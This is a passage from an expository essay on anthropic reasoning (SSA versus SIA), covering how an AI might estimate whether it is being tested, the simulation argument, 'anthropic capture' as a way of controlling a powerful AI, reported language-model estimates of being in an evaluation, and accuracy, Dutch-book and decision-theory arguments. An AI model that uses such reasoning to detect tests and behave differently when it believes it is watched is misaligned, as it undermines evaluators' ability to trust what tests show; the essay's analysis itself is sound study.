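Enlarging the reference class brings SSA close to SIA here too, because the class is then almost the same size on both hypotheses. Suppose the class also includes observers who can tell they are not in an episode like this, such as humans or AI systems doing obviously different work. If there are 10,000 of them on either hypothesis, the credence an AI following SSA should give to a test falls from 25% to 7.3%. With a million it is 0.3%, and with a billion it is 0.2%, the same as under SIA. An AI that follows SSA can therefore think a test fairly likely or very unlikely, depending on whether its reference class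 contains only a few thousand similar episodes or all the minds on Earth.

Ordinary evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor under both rules, but the resulting credences can still be far apart. Suppose some feature of the episode appears in every test and in one in ten real episodes. If the AI notices it and keeps the same reference class, its odds of being in a test rise by a factor of ten. Its credence goes from 25% to 77% under SSA, and from 0.2% to 2% under SIA.

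### What to count

These figures come from counting episodes, but one could also count running copies of the AI or steps of computation. A computer can hold one copy of a language model (an AI that produces text) in memory and use it for many conversations at once. Suppose 1,000 tests all use one copy, while 1,000 real conversations are spread over ten other copies. An AI that counts conversations would have a credence of 50% that it is being tested, while one that counts copies would have a credence of about 9%, because only one copy in eleven is running tests.

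Conversations seem a better unit to count than copies. When an AI answers, it can take into account only the text of its current conversation, so two conversations on the same copy can involve quite different evidence. SSA and SIA both count the cases where someone has the same evidence as the reasoner, and for an AI those cases are conversations.

Counting steps is closer to Bostrom's idea of observer-moments. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and we could treat each step as a separate moment. Suppose there are 1,000 tests of 1,000 steps each and 1,000 real conversations of 10,000 steps each. One step in eleven belongs to a test, so it might seem that the model's credence that it is being tested should again be 9%.

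But the AI can usually see the earlier text and tell how far the conversation has gone. Each conversation has only one step 500, so at that step the chance of a test is 50%, as it was when we counted conversations. At step 5,000 the AI can rule out a test. The people who spent one or two hours in dark rooms had no such record, which is why counting moments changed their answer. An AI would be in their position if the operators removed the earlier text and left no sign of its length.

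The unit still makes some difference under SSA when the AI is unsure how many conversations there are. If there are the 1,000 tests and either 1,000 or 999,000 real conversations, with the same lengths as before, and the reference class is all their steps, the long real conversations enlarge the class more than the short tests do. At step 500, SSA then gives a 32% credence that the AI is in a test, instead of 25%. SIA still gives 0.2%, because it counts only the steps at which the AI would have this evidence.

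These principles are harder to apply to exact duplicates. Suppose a company runs each test on two machines for reliability, with both performing the same computation on the same text, but runs each real conversation on only one. With 1,000 tests and 1,000 real conversations, two thirds of the runs are tests if the AI counts each run separately, but only half are if it counts identical runs as one. FNC doesn't settle which count to use, because it considers only whether anyone has this evidence, not how many do. Under SIA, the AI counts the observers who might be it, but SIA has no rule for whether two identical computations are two observers or one.

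### Whether the AI has to be conscious

The calculation about tests doesn't require the AI to be conscious. A weather program can give a 70% chance of rain without experiencing anything, and we can ask whether its data support that figure. Similarly, we can ask what probability an AI should give to being in a test, given its evidence.

Under SSA, whether an AI is conscious can matter because it can affect which reference class the AI belongs to. If the class contains all conscious observers and the AI is one of them, it shares the class with about eight billion living humans, and its credence that it is being tested falls to about 0.2%. If the AI is not conscious, it needs another class, perhaps one of similar AI episodes, and its credence would return to 25%. An AI that follows SSA and is unsure whether it is conscious may therefore be unsure which class to use. Under SIA, it doesn't need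 to settle whether it is conscious, provided we count any system with its evidence as an observer.

A human starts with different information because she knows she is conscious. If she wonders whether her world is real, she can rule out being an unconscious imitation of a person.

### The simulation argument

The best-known argument about this question about humans is in Bostrom (2003). *Are you living in a computer simulation?* considers what an advanced civilisation could do with its computers. It assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, for example if the program reproduced a human brain down to the individual synapses (the connections between nerve cells). Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humanity would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so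 it could simulate at least a million such histories every second. Simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because the program could leave out distant or microscopic details until somebody looked at them.

Bostrom concludes that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to reach this advanced stage.
2. Almost none of those that reach it are interested in running many simulations of people like their ancestors.
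3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument is a short calculation. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that reach the advanced stage, q the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and N the average number of histories that each interested civilisation simulates. If simulated and original histories contain the same number of people on average, then:

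share of people who live in simulations = pqN/(pqN + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred survives, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one simulates a million histories. Then pqN is 100, and about 99% of people live in simulations. Since N could be far larger than a million, the share of people in simulations can be small only if p or q is extremely close to zero.

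In Sean Carroll's interview *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, Bostrom says that the simulation argument uses anthropic reasoning only in its last step, from "most people like us are simulated" to "we are probably simulated". For that step he uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing I know makes my experiences more or less likely to be simulated than theirs, then my credence that I am simulated should be x.

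Bostrom illustrates the indifference principle in his simulation argument with an example from genetics. Suppose that 30% of people carry a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effect. Anyone who has not been tested should have a credence of 30% that she carries it, even though everyone's experiences are different. The principle applies only when we have no information about which group we belong to. In the doomsday argument we do have such information, because we know which century we live in, so Bostrom can doubt that argument and still accept the simulation argument.

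In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) answers the objection that we might belong to an early generation, before any people are simulated. He grants that this is possible, but argues that if simulated people will greatly outnumber non-simulated people and nobody can tell which generation they are in, almost everyone who guesses "early" will be wrong.

### When the share of simulations is unknown

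SSA and SIA agree when we know the proportion, as they did with the tests, so Bostrom's last step doesn't require us to choose between them. But nobody knows what share of people are simulated, and when that share is unknown the two rules give very different answers.

Suppose that exactly one of the three claims is true and that each has a prior of one third. There are no simulated people under the first two, and a thousand for every unsimulated person under the third. The number of unsimulated people is the same in each case. If the reference class is everyone who has human-type experiences, SSA gives a credence of about one third that I am simulated. SIA weights the three cases 1 : 1 : 1,001, so my credence becomes 1,000/1,003, or 99.7%. Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis only a "substantial probability" and usually declines to name a figure. A follower of SIA who shared his uncertainty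 about the three claims would find it hard to avoid a higher credence.

Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, reaches a high credence that we are simulated without assuming SIA. He thinks good evidence that most people are simulated is hard to get, because if we are simulated, we can learn little from our observations about how many people live outside simulations. He asks instead what we should expect if we are *not* simulated.

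In his example, someone who supposes that she is unsimulated has a credence of 90% that there are no simulated people like her and 10% that there are a hundred for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10. There are three possibilities, with these relative weights:

No simulations exist, and she is unsimulated: 9

Simulations exist, and she is unsimulated: 1

Simulations exist, and she is simulated: 100

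The third weight is a hundred times the second because, in a world with simulations, simulated people outnumber the others a hundred to one. The odds that she is simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or ten to one, even though she started out thinking that simulations probably don't exist. Thomas proves that in general the odds are at least as high as this expected ratio if her only evidence is that she belongs to the reference class.

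SIA gives the same ten to one if the 90% and 10% are priors and the number of unsimulated people is the same in both worlds. With those priors, SSA gives her only a 9.9% chance of being simulated. A follower of SSA can still accept Thomas's proof, but she will deny that his percentages are right for someone who supposes she is unsimulated. To reach those percentages on that supposition, she would need to start with a credence of about 92% that simulations exist. As with Thomas's reply to the doomsday argument, much depends on whether our ordinary judgements apply before or after we assume something about our own place.

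### Whether the simulated people share our evidence

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson distinguishes five readings of Bostrom's indifference principle and argues that none of them supports Bostrom's conclusion. He thinks two are false, two do not imply the conclusion, and the fifth needs a further assumption that we have no reason to make.

Thomas discusses a related difficulty about evidence. We would ordinarily say we know that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Most simulated worlds are probably not like that, because it takes much less computation to simulate an inhabited region and make the rest look real. If the age and emptiness of the universe are part of our evidence, then most simulated people don't share that evidence, so we can't count them when we ask whether simulated people with our evidence outnumber unsimulated ones. Thomas tentatively replies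 that our evidence may be only that the universe *looks* old and empty, as it does to them too.

An AI faces the same choice on a smaller scale when a text gives it the date. If it treats the date as known, it can rule out every test that uses a false date. If its evidence is only that the text gives this date, those tests remain possible. The second description of its evidence seems more accurate if the AI has no other way to find out the date.

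The more specifically I describe myself, the fewer simulated people are likely to fit the description. A class containing only people with exactly my memories may have no simulated members. A much wider class has plenty, but I may know something that makes me unlike most of them. Thomas prefers a class of people living on slight variants of twenty-first-century Earth, and doubts that details such as a name and address make much difference to whether someone is simulated.

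Bostrom and others have claimed that discovering many simulations in our world should make us confident that we are in one. Thomas disagrees, and gives the example of a world whose people create 100 simulated worlds, each containing 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,100 are simulated, but only 101 contain simulations. Someone who knows this structure and finds simulations in her own world must be in one of those 101, of which 100 are simulated. Her odds of being simulated therefore fall from 10,100:1 to 100:1. In real life, we would also learn from the discovery that simulations are possible, so its overall effect is hard to judge.

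### Anthropic capture

In 2014 Bostrom named a possible way of controlling a powerful AI "anthropic capture". An AI that takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation would try to behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward, even if there is no simulation.

How likely an AI should think it is that it is simulated depends partly on which principle it follows. Suppose it assigns a prior of 1% to there being one unsimulated system and a million simulated ones, all with the same evidence it has, and 99% to there being only the unsimulated system. Under SSA, if the reference class contains only these systems, its credence that it is simulated stays at about 1%. Under SIA, that credence rises to about 99.99%.

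The AI can't infer what its simulators want from either rule. They might reward helping people, or they might only be observing and have no preference about how it behaves. An AI could be nearly certain that it was simulated and still have no idea what would earn a reward, so a high credence is not enough for anthropic capture.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that considerations about simulations will affect what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) chooses to do. He sees no radical consequences for people, and recommends that we keep brushing our teeth and being kind to others. But he suggests that very prominent people may have an extra reason to suspect they are simulated, if simulators are most interested in such people and run partial simulations centred on them. If so, an AI with a decisive role in history might have a similar reason.

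### What language models answer

A few people have asked language models to reason about their own position. In 2026 the blogger sphelps published such conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in *Can Anthropic’s Models Reason Anthropically*. He thinks these questions are more informative than asking a model whether it is conscious, because models learn from a lot of human writing about machine consciousness and tend to agree with whoever is asking.

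He first asked the model for its credence that the conversation was part of an evaluation, and for the priors and likelihoods behind it. The model started from a prior of 5–10% and ended at 35%, so it treated the details of the conversation as roughly five to ten times as likely in a test as in ordinary use. It counted the question itself as evidence of a test, and the user's files from earlier work as evidence against one.

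sphelps then asked it to imagine changes to the conversation. The model gave 0.65 if the user had an Anthropic email address, 0.55 if there were no files from earlier work, and 0.10 if the question had come after twenty turns of ordinary programming. As a check, it subtracted the 0.20 that it had credited to the files from 0.55 and recovered its original 0.35. This proves little, since the 0.20 was simply the difference between those two numbers.

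The same prompt asked what "naive SIA" would imply, and suggested that tests vastly outnumber ordinary uses of such a question. The model guessed that there were between 1,000 and 100,000 tests of this kind a year and between 10 and 100 ordinary conversations, and gave a probability of 0.999 that it was in a test. But SSA gives the same ratio as SIA when the counts are known. If instead each count is equally likely to be at either end of its range, independently of the other, SIA gives 99.9% and SSA, with only these conversations in the reference class, gives 97.5%.

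The model then wrote that 0.999 used the wrong reference class, and that it should count only conversations that shared this one's detailed context. It gave a corrected figure of about 0.45, which it called its real credence now. The narrower count is sensible, but SIA requires it from the start. The change from 0.35 to 0.45 is also hard to interpret. The prompt had invited the model to admit that its first figure was too high or too low, so it may have been responding to the pressure as much as to the argument. We can't tell from one conversation whether either figure was accurate, and sphelps agrees that judging a model's credences would take many trials.

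In another conversation he asked the same model what it could infer from its own existence. One of its answers was a doomsday argument for AI. It said that it was among the earliest capable language models, and that under SSA this was mild evidence that few more such systems would run or that progress would slow, though it called the argument "suspect". If such systems are the reference class, the evidence could be strong. SSA would lower the credence of a future with a million times as many of them by a factor of a million, relative to one in which they soon stopped, and SIA would cancel this shift.

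*What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, a second post by sphelps, compares how OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 answered the same prompt. He tried Claude both on its website and in a programming tool. He told each model to treat the conversation as its only sample of the world since its training ended, and to list what it could infer and how confident it was. Each model also had to mark each inference as "ordinary" or as "anthropic", meaning that the inference depended on the model's own status as an observer.

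GPT-5.5 made forty inferences and marked only four as anthropic. One was that it was probably one of many short-lived runs, in which it had "high" confidence (defined as about 90–98%). On the website, Claude was highly confident that the text gave the date as 9 May 2026, but had only "medium-high" confidence that this was the real date, because it might be in a test with a fixed date. In the programming tool, Claude was highly confident that the prompt resembled an evaluation. Gemini was 99% confident that electricity grids and the internet were still working, and marked this as anthropic because otherwise it could not be running.

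Gemini's inference involves a selection effect, since a model that is not running cannot observe that the power is off. But the inference requires neither SSA nor SIA, because it depends on what must be true for the model to run at all, not on how many observers there are. The same is true of reading a date and doubting whether it is genuine. To find out which rule a model follows, we would need to give it a case where the number of observers is uncertain, such as the 1,000 tests with either 1,000 or 999,000 real episodes, and see whether its answer is closer to 25% or to 0.2%. An answer of 0.2% would fit SIA, but also SSA with a very large reference class.

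## Whether bets, accuracy or frequencies can decide between them

Most of the arguments so far depend on judgements about cases, such as whether Adam should expect a deer or whether a philosopher may overrule physicists, and people who lean towards different rules tend to judge those cases differently. Some philosophers have looked for tests that avoid such judgements. A good credence should be accurate, match how often things happen, and not lead people into bets that are certain to lose money. The machine that makes one person on heads and ten on tails is simple enough to apply all three tests to. Before a person sees her room number, SSA gives heads 1/2 and SIA gives it 1/11.

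### Accuracy

One common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the coin landed heads, a credence of 0.8 in heads has an error of 0.2², or 0.04. Squaring matters because a forecaster who thinks rain is 80% likely expects the smallest squared error if he announces 80%, but the smallest unsquared error if he announces 100%.

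Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, apply this measure to Sleeping Beauty, and the same calculation works for the rooms. Everyone who wakes has the same evidence, so suppose they all have the same credence x in heads. On heads, one person has an error of (1 − x)². On tails, ten people have an error of x² each. We can either add up the errors in each world or average them:

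Expected total error: 1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × 10x²

Expected average error: 1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x²

| Credence in heads | Expected total error | Expected average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/11 | 0.45 (the minimum) | 0.42 |
| 1/2 | 1.38 | 0.25 (the minimum) |

Someone who wants the smallest total error should therefore agree with SIA, and someone who wants the smallest average error should agree with SSA. In Sleeping Beauty's case, Kierland and Monton find no conclusive argument for either goal. If she wants all her opinions to be accurate, she should add her errors from both days. If she cares only about the opinion she has now, they think the average over the days is her best estimate of its error. They conclude that 1/3 and 1/2 are both permissible answers.

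They are stricter when the coin determines how many people exist, as it does in the rooms. They argue that a person should try to get her own beliefs right, and not make them less accurate so that other people's are more accurate. She should therefore minimise the average error and answer 1/2. They allow that she might have a moral reason to prefer 1/11. If each person suffered pain in proportion to her own error, a utilitarian would want the credence with the smallest total error.

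Kierland and Monton also give a version of the objection about Olum's crank. Their hypothesis is that the world splits into a billion duplicates every second. Under SIA, even a prior of one in a billion billion would rise to even odds after two seconds. Frank Arntzenius, who counts duplicates in this way, told them that he gives the hypothesis zero probability. They think this is unreasonable, because with a prior of zero not even God's testimony could persuade him.

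The argument for averaging assumes part of what it is meant to prove. A woman in one of the rooms needs a probability that she is in the tails world before she can calculate the expected error of her own credence. Kierland and Monton use the coin's chance of 1/2, but a follower of SIA uses 10/11. If x is her credence in heads, her expected error is then 1/11 × (1 − x)² + 10/11 × x², which is smallest when x is 1/11. She reaches this answer by considering only her own accuracy. Expected squared error, calculated with a person's existing credence, is always smallest at that credence, so minimizing it can't determine which credence to start with.

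Averaging also brings back the problem of the reference class. Suppose the woman learns that she is in room 1 and averages only over people with this evidence. There is one such person in each world, so her best credence in heads is 1/2. That was also her credence before she looked, and no coherent updating can produce this pair of answers. Kierland and Monton accept the equivalent pair for Sleeping Beauty because they think ordinary Bayesian updating is sometimes inappropriate for self-locating beliefs. She could instead average over all ten people on tails. The other nine know that the coin landed tails and have no error, so the expected average error is 1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x²/10, where x is her credence in heads. This is smallest at x = 10/11, the answer SSA gives when the reference class is everyone in the rooms.

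Builes's *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* supports answering 1/2 throughout. Time-slice rationality is the view that what you should believe now depends only on your present state of mind, not on what you believed earlier or will believe later. Builes argues that anyone who accepts this view should also accept that essentially indexical information, such as "this is room 1", is never evidence about anything non-indexical, such as the coin. This seems to have the same drawback as the narrowest reference class, because the woman with the blue door would learn nothing about how many doors are blue.

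### Frequencies

In a thousand tosses, about 500 land heads and 500 land tails, so the machine makes about 500 people after heads and 5,000 after tails. Half of the tosses are heads, but only one person in eleven wakes after heads. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that being well calibrated is ambiguous in the same way. Someone with a credence of 1/2 should be wrong half the time, but that could mean half of all guesses or half of all tosses.

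Counting tosses does not fully match SSA either. About a thousand people wake in room 1, half of them after heads, so for a person who knows that she is in room 1, counting people and counting tosses both give heads a probability of 1/2. To get SSA's 10/11, we have to add a step that is not part of the experiment, in which we pick one person at random from each toss and keep only the tosses where that person is in room 1. This leaves about 500 heads and 50 tails.

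Repeating the experiment also changes the question. If there really are a thousand machines, and the reference class is everyone they make, followers of SSA agree that about one person in eleven is in a heads room. The table shows how SSA's answer changes with the number of machines, while SIA's stays at 9.1%.

| Number of machines that really run | Credence in heads under SSA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
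| 2 | 29.5% |
| 10 | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% |

A follower of SSA can therefore accept the frequency of one in eleven but deny that it applies to a single toss, where only one of the two groups exists. This is the disagreement between Olum and his opponents over whether to treat possible people like actual ones, and imagining a series of tosses doesn't resolve it.

### Bets that are sure to lose

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept individually, but that together guarantee her a loss. Many philosophers think a credence that exposes someone to a Dutch book is irrational. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a Dutch book that Christopher Hitchcock devised against people who answer 1/2 in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

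To apply Hitchcock's idea to the rooms, we need somebody who can bet before the toss. Suppose one woman goes to sleep on Sunday. If the coin lands heads, she wakes once, in room 1. If it lands tails, she wakes in each of the ten rooms on successive days, and a drug erases her memory each night. On Sunday a bookmaker sells her a ticket for £55 that pays £110 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for £10 that pays £20 on heads. If her credence in heads is always 1/2, both prices are fair, and he can lower them slightly to make sure she buys.

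| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | −£55 | +£55 |
| Tickets she buys on waking | +£10 | −£100 |
| Total | −£45 | −£45 |

A follower of SIA would escape, because when she wakes she thinks a £10 ticket is worth only an eleventh of £20, or £1.82, and refuses it.

A bookmaker might try to trap her in a similar way. On Sunday he sells her a ticket for £50 that pays £100 on heads, and in room 1 he sells her a ticket for £85 that pays £100 on tails. She pays £135 and gets back £100 however the coin lands. But he must sell the second ticket only in room 1, so he has to know something she doesn't. If she knew his plan, she could infer from the offer that she was in room 1, and she would refuse to pay more than £50. The bookmaker in Hitchcock's Dutch book needs no such advantage, because he could sleep when she does and lose his memory too.

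*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* mentions another Dutch book, by Joseph Halpern, against people who answer 1/3. The paper argues that falling for a Dutch book doesn't show that Beauty is irrational, at least if she answers 1/2.

### Counting one ticket or ten

Whether Hitchcock's book works depends on how the woman makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, she considers only what her choice will cause, while under evidential decision theory, she considers what she should expect to happen if she makes that choice. Since she has the same information each time she wakes, buying a ticket today is evidence that she buys one every time. Conitzer reports that Arntzenius saw how this affects her calculation, and that Kai Draper and Joel Pust used it against Hitchcock.

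Suppose she follows SSA and evidential decision theory. If she buys the £10 ticket, she expects to gain £10 on heads and lose £100 on tails. With even odds, that is an average loss of £45, so she refuses.

The connection is clearer with a ticket that pays £1 on tails, offered at the same price each time she wakes. On Sunday, her expected profit from a plan to buy at price x is 1/2 × 10(1 − x) − 1/2 × x. This is positive as long as x is below 10/11, or 90.9 pence. When she wakes, the most she will pay is:

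| | If she counts only this ticket | If she treats her choice as settling all ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50p | 90.9p |
| SIA | 90.9p | 99p |

Rachael Briggs proved that two of these combinations are safe from Dutch books as long as the woman has the same information each time she wakes. Let P(w) be the prior probability of a world w, n(w) the number of times she wakes in it, and X(w) her profit there on one ticket. In both combinations, she buys if the sum of P(w) × n(w) × X(w) over the worlds is positive. The factor n(w) comes from her credence under SIA and causal decision theory, and from counting the tickets under SSA and evidential decision theory.

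If she follows SIA and also treats her choice as settling what she does on all ten wakings, she counts those wakings twice. Suppose she pays 70p on Sunday for a ticket that pays £1.45 on heads, then pays 95p on each waking for a ticket that pays £1 on tails. On heads, she gains 75p on the Sunday ticket and loses 95p on her single waking. On tails, she loses 70p on the Sunday ticket and gains 5p on each of the ten wakings, so she loses 20p overall in both cases.

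SSA is not completely safe even when she counts all ten tickets. Draper and Pust suggested a different book, in which Beauty learns that it is Monday before she bets. In the rooms, suppose the woman pays £45 on Sunday for a ticket that pays £100 on tails. She later sees that she is in room 1, and SSA now gives heads a credence of 10/11, so £80 seems a good price for a ticket that pays £100 on heads. She buys it, and has then paid £125 for a certain £100. She wakes in room 1 exactly once on either outcome, so she has no other tickets to count under evidential decision theory. The book fails if her credence stays at 1/2, so the version of SSA that is safe with evidential decision theory uses the narrowest reference class.

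But with that class, the woman who finds a blue door still gives tails a credence of 1/2, although nine doors are blue on tails and only one on heads. If she shares her winnings with everyone else and treats her choice as settling what they all do, she will pay up to 90p for a ticket that pays £1 on tails, because she expects nine people to buy it on tails and only one on heads. That is the right price for someone who is 90% confident of tails. Her bets are sensible even though she seems to have learned nothing from the door, so good bets don't show that a credence is reasonable.

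*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) makes a similar point about games in which a player forgets what she has done. To calculate the value of an action, she needs both a way of forming beliefs about where she is in the game and a decision theory. The paper considers two ways of combining them. Under each, the best plan made in advance is an equilibrium, so she has no reason to depart from it at any single point.

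An equilibrium can still be a bad plan. Suppose the woman receives £1,000 if the coin landed tails and she presses a button on all ten days, and each press costs £1. If she follows causal decision theory and expects not to press on the other days, she has no reason to press today, however confident she is of tails, whereas she would press if she followed evidential decision theory.

### Which decision theory to use

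If we knew that causal decision theory was right, Hitchcock's Dutch book would be a strong argument for SIA. Conitzer supports this with a Dutch book against evidential decision theory. In his example, a woman wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. She wakes twice whatever happens, so SSA and SIA agree that when she wakes in a white room, the second coin has a 2/3 chance of having landed "opposite".

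Before the experiment, she buys a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can buy a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if the coin landed "opposite". If she buys every ticket, she spends 44 and receives 42 on grey, and spends 68 and receives 66 on opposite, so she loses 2 either way.

Under causal decision theory, she thinks the ticket in the white room is worth 2/3 × 33, or 22, and refuses it. Under evidential decision theory, buying it is evidence that she would also buy in a black room, since nothing about the colours affects her reasoning. She therefore expects a gain of 18 on opposite and a loss of 24 on grey:

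2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

So she buys and loses. Her calculation is biased because being in the white room has already ruled out the only case in which she would lose money in a black room.

She could avoid the loss by not treating her choice in the white room as evidence of what she would do in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable, because if we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well. He also shows that the Dutch book works without memory loss, against two women who reason alike and share a bank account. He blames evidential decision theory for the loss, rather than the answer of 1/2. But the defence of that answer against Hitchcock depends on evidential decision theory.

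*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the answer of 1/2 by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. Causal decision theory also has a well-known difficulty, Newcomb's problem. A person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, she takes both boxes, because her choice can't change what is in them. If the predictor is reliable, people who take only the closed box end up much richer.

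*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines whether different self-locating beliefs could fix this. If the predictor simulates the person, she may be the simulation, in which case her choice affects whether the box is full. In one example, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates her and fills the box only if the simulation takes the closed box alone. She chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, so her credence that she is the simulation is 1/4 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA.

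With $1,000 in the open box, she takes only the closed one under either rule. The rules come apart if we raise the sum to $400,000. A plan to take only the closed box then earns $750,000 on average, and a plan to take both earns $650,000. Under causal decision theory, the advantage of taking only the closed box is:

SSA: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000

SIA: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 = about $66,700

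So she follows the better plan under SIA and the worse one under SSA. Cooper and colleagues extend this approach to many other problems, but it can fail if the predictor's behaviour changes abruptly with small changes in how likely she is to choose one box. In some of these cases, no reasonable set of self-locating beliefs makes causal decision theory fit the best plan. Cooper and colleagues are also looking for beliefs that lead to good actions, and such beliefs may not be well supported by evidence.

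### Acting without a self-locating credence

If the aim is to follow the best plan, it may be simpler to choose the plan directly. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends that AI systems and teams judge each action by how it changes the outcome they would have expected before the game began. Armstrong goes further and does without self-locating credences. In his anthropic decision theory, an agent needs only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, her values, and the connections between her decisions and other people's.

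In the original case, where the machine creates separate people, each of them could be offered a ticket that costs £x and pays £1 on tails. They are identical, so either all of them buy or none do. Someone who cares about everyone's total winnings values the purchase at 1/2 × 10(1 − x) − 1/2 × x and will pay up to 90.9p, the limit SIA implies. If she cares about average winnings instead, she values it at 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x and will pay up to 50p, the limit SSA implies. She doesn't have to estimate which room she is in for either calculation.

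Armstrong supports these prices by imagining that the machine copies a woman who existed before the toss. She would choose a price in advance and want her copies to keep to it. He argues that people without such a predecessor should choose the same price, because they face the same options and consequences. It would be strange for them to pay to find out whether she had existed.

The average depends on who is included. If the buyer also cares about a hundred outsiders who don't bet, the most she will pay rises from 50p to 90.2p. Including them has the same effect as adding a hundred people to the reference class under SSA. Armstrong therefore sees the reference class as closely analogous to the population whose average welfare one cares about.

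Selfish people are harder to classify. Suppose there are ten possible women, and heads creates one of them at random. A woman who cares only about her own body ignores the heads worlds in which somebody else exists, so she weights heads by a tenth and pays up to 90.9p. A woman who identifies with whichever psychologically identical person exists on heads counts every heads world. On tails she still cares only about herself, so she pays up to 50p.

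Dutch books don't settle whether separate people should use SSA or SIA. If each person keeps their own money and buys one of Hitchcock's £10 tickets on heads, each of the ten people loses £10 on tails and the single person gains £10 on heads, so nobody is certain to lose. Armstrong points out that Dutch book arguments for SIA assume something about how much the bettors care about one another.

He applies the theory to two of the best-known puzzles. A presumptuous philosopher who cares about total winnings will bet on T2 at a trillion to one, because a trillion times as many philosophers like him will win if it is true. A philosopher who is selfish in the psychological sense will bet only at even odds. On this account, accepting the extreme odds doesn't require extreme confidence about physics.

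In the doomsday case, suppose an event with probability 1/2 would raise the total number of humans from 200 billion to 200 trillion. A person who cares about average welfare can choose a ticket that pays £1 if this event happens or one that pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. She values the coin ticket about 500 times as highly because £1 adds very little to the average in a population of 200 trillion, though her choice may make it look as if she expects extinction.

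For people who are not identical, Armstrong uses a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how their decisions are related that becomes true if they all hold it. For identical people, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not. An agent who follows his theory adopts such a belief with anyone who would do the same. People with different interests might prefer different linkings, and Armstrong acknowledges that the theory needs an agreed way to divide the gains between them.

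### Whether this settles what to believe

People who know what they value can use Armstrong's theory to decide what to do, but not to work out how confident they should be that the coin landed heads. He doesn't see this as a loss, because he thinks probability is the wrong tool here. Frequencies and Dutch books usually give us reason to use probabilities, but in these cases they no longer give a single answer. He also distrusts our sense that there must be an answer, since our ancestors never had to cope with duplication or induced amnesia.

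But people want to know some things without planning to act on them, as when a cosmologist wonders whether the universe is large. If two women wake in plain rooms and one pays 91p for a ticket while the other pays 50p, they may differ only in how much they care about other people, so we can't tell from the prices whether they disagree about the coin.

Someone who wants only to be accurate could try to apply Armstrong's method by treating her credence as an action and its accuracy as the payoff. She would then have to decide whether she values the total or the average accuracy of everyone in the rooms. As in Kierland and Monton's calculation, her credence in heads would be 1/11 if she values the total and 1/2 if she values the average. This is hard to accept as an account of belief, because if she switched from valuing the average to valuing the total, she would have to become much more confident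 of tails without learning anything about the coin.

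## Whether idealized deliberators could settle the question

Accuracy, frequencies and bets do not show which rule is right, so anyone who wants to know whether the universe is large, and not only how to act, has to keep thinking about the rules themselves. Some researchers define the right answer for an AI as whatever humans would conclude under ideal conditions, so it matters for AI whether more thought would settle the question. If humans would never agree about SSA and SIA even under those conditions, an AI built on this definition would have no settled view about the size of the universe or about whether it is being tested.

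In a well-known definition of this kind, *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without limit. Christiano calls this HCH and considers it the best way he knows to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he says it has plenty of problems. A commenter asked what HCH could achieve with ten levels of Hughs if each Hugh had one day and ten questions, which adds up to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic.

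An older proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, has an AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

### What more thought can supply

Suppose Hugh has to decide between SSA and SIA. He could pass much of the work to his copies, asking one whether a certain proof is valid and another what SIA implies about a certain kind of universe. These questions have answers that other copies can check.

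Hugh would probably find mistakes in the arguments, as ordinary philosophers have. Bradley argued that Monton's doomsday argument for people who don't know their birth rank fails. *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided* (Burock 2022) finds problems in three popular arguments for answering 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem. One appeals to long-run frequencies, one to Elga's claim of symmetry between the wakings, and one to new information that Beauty supposedly gains when she wakes.

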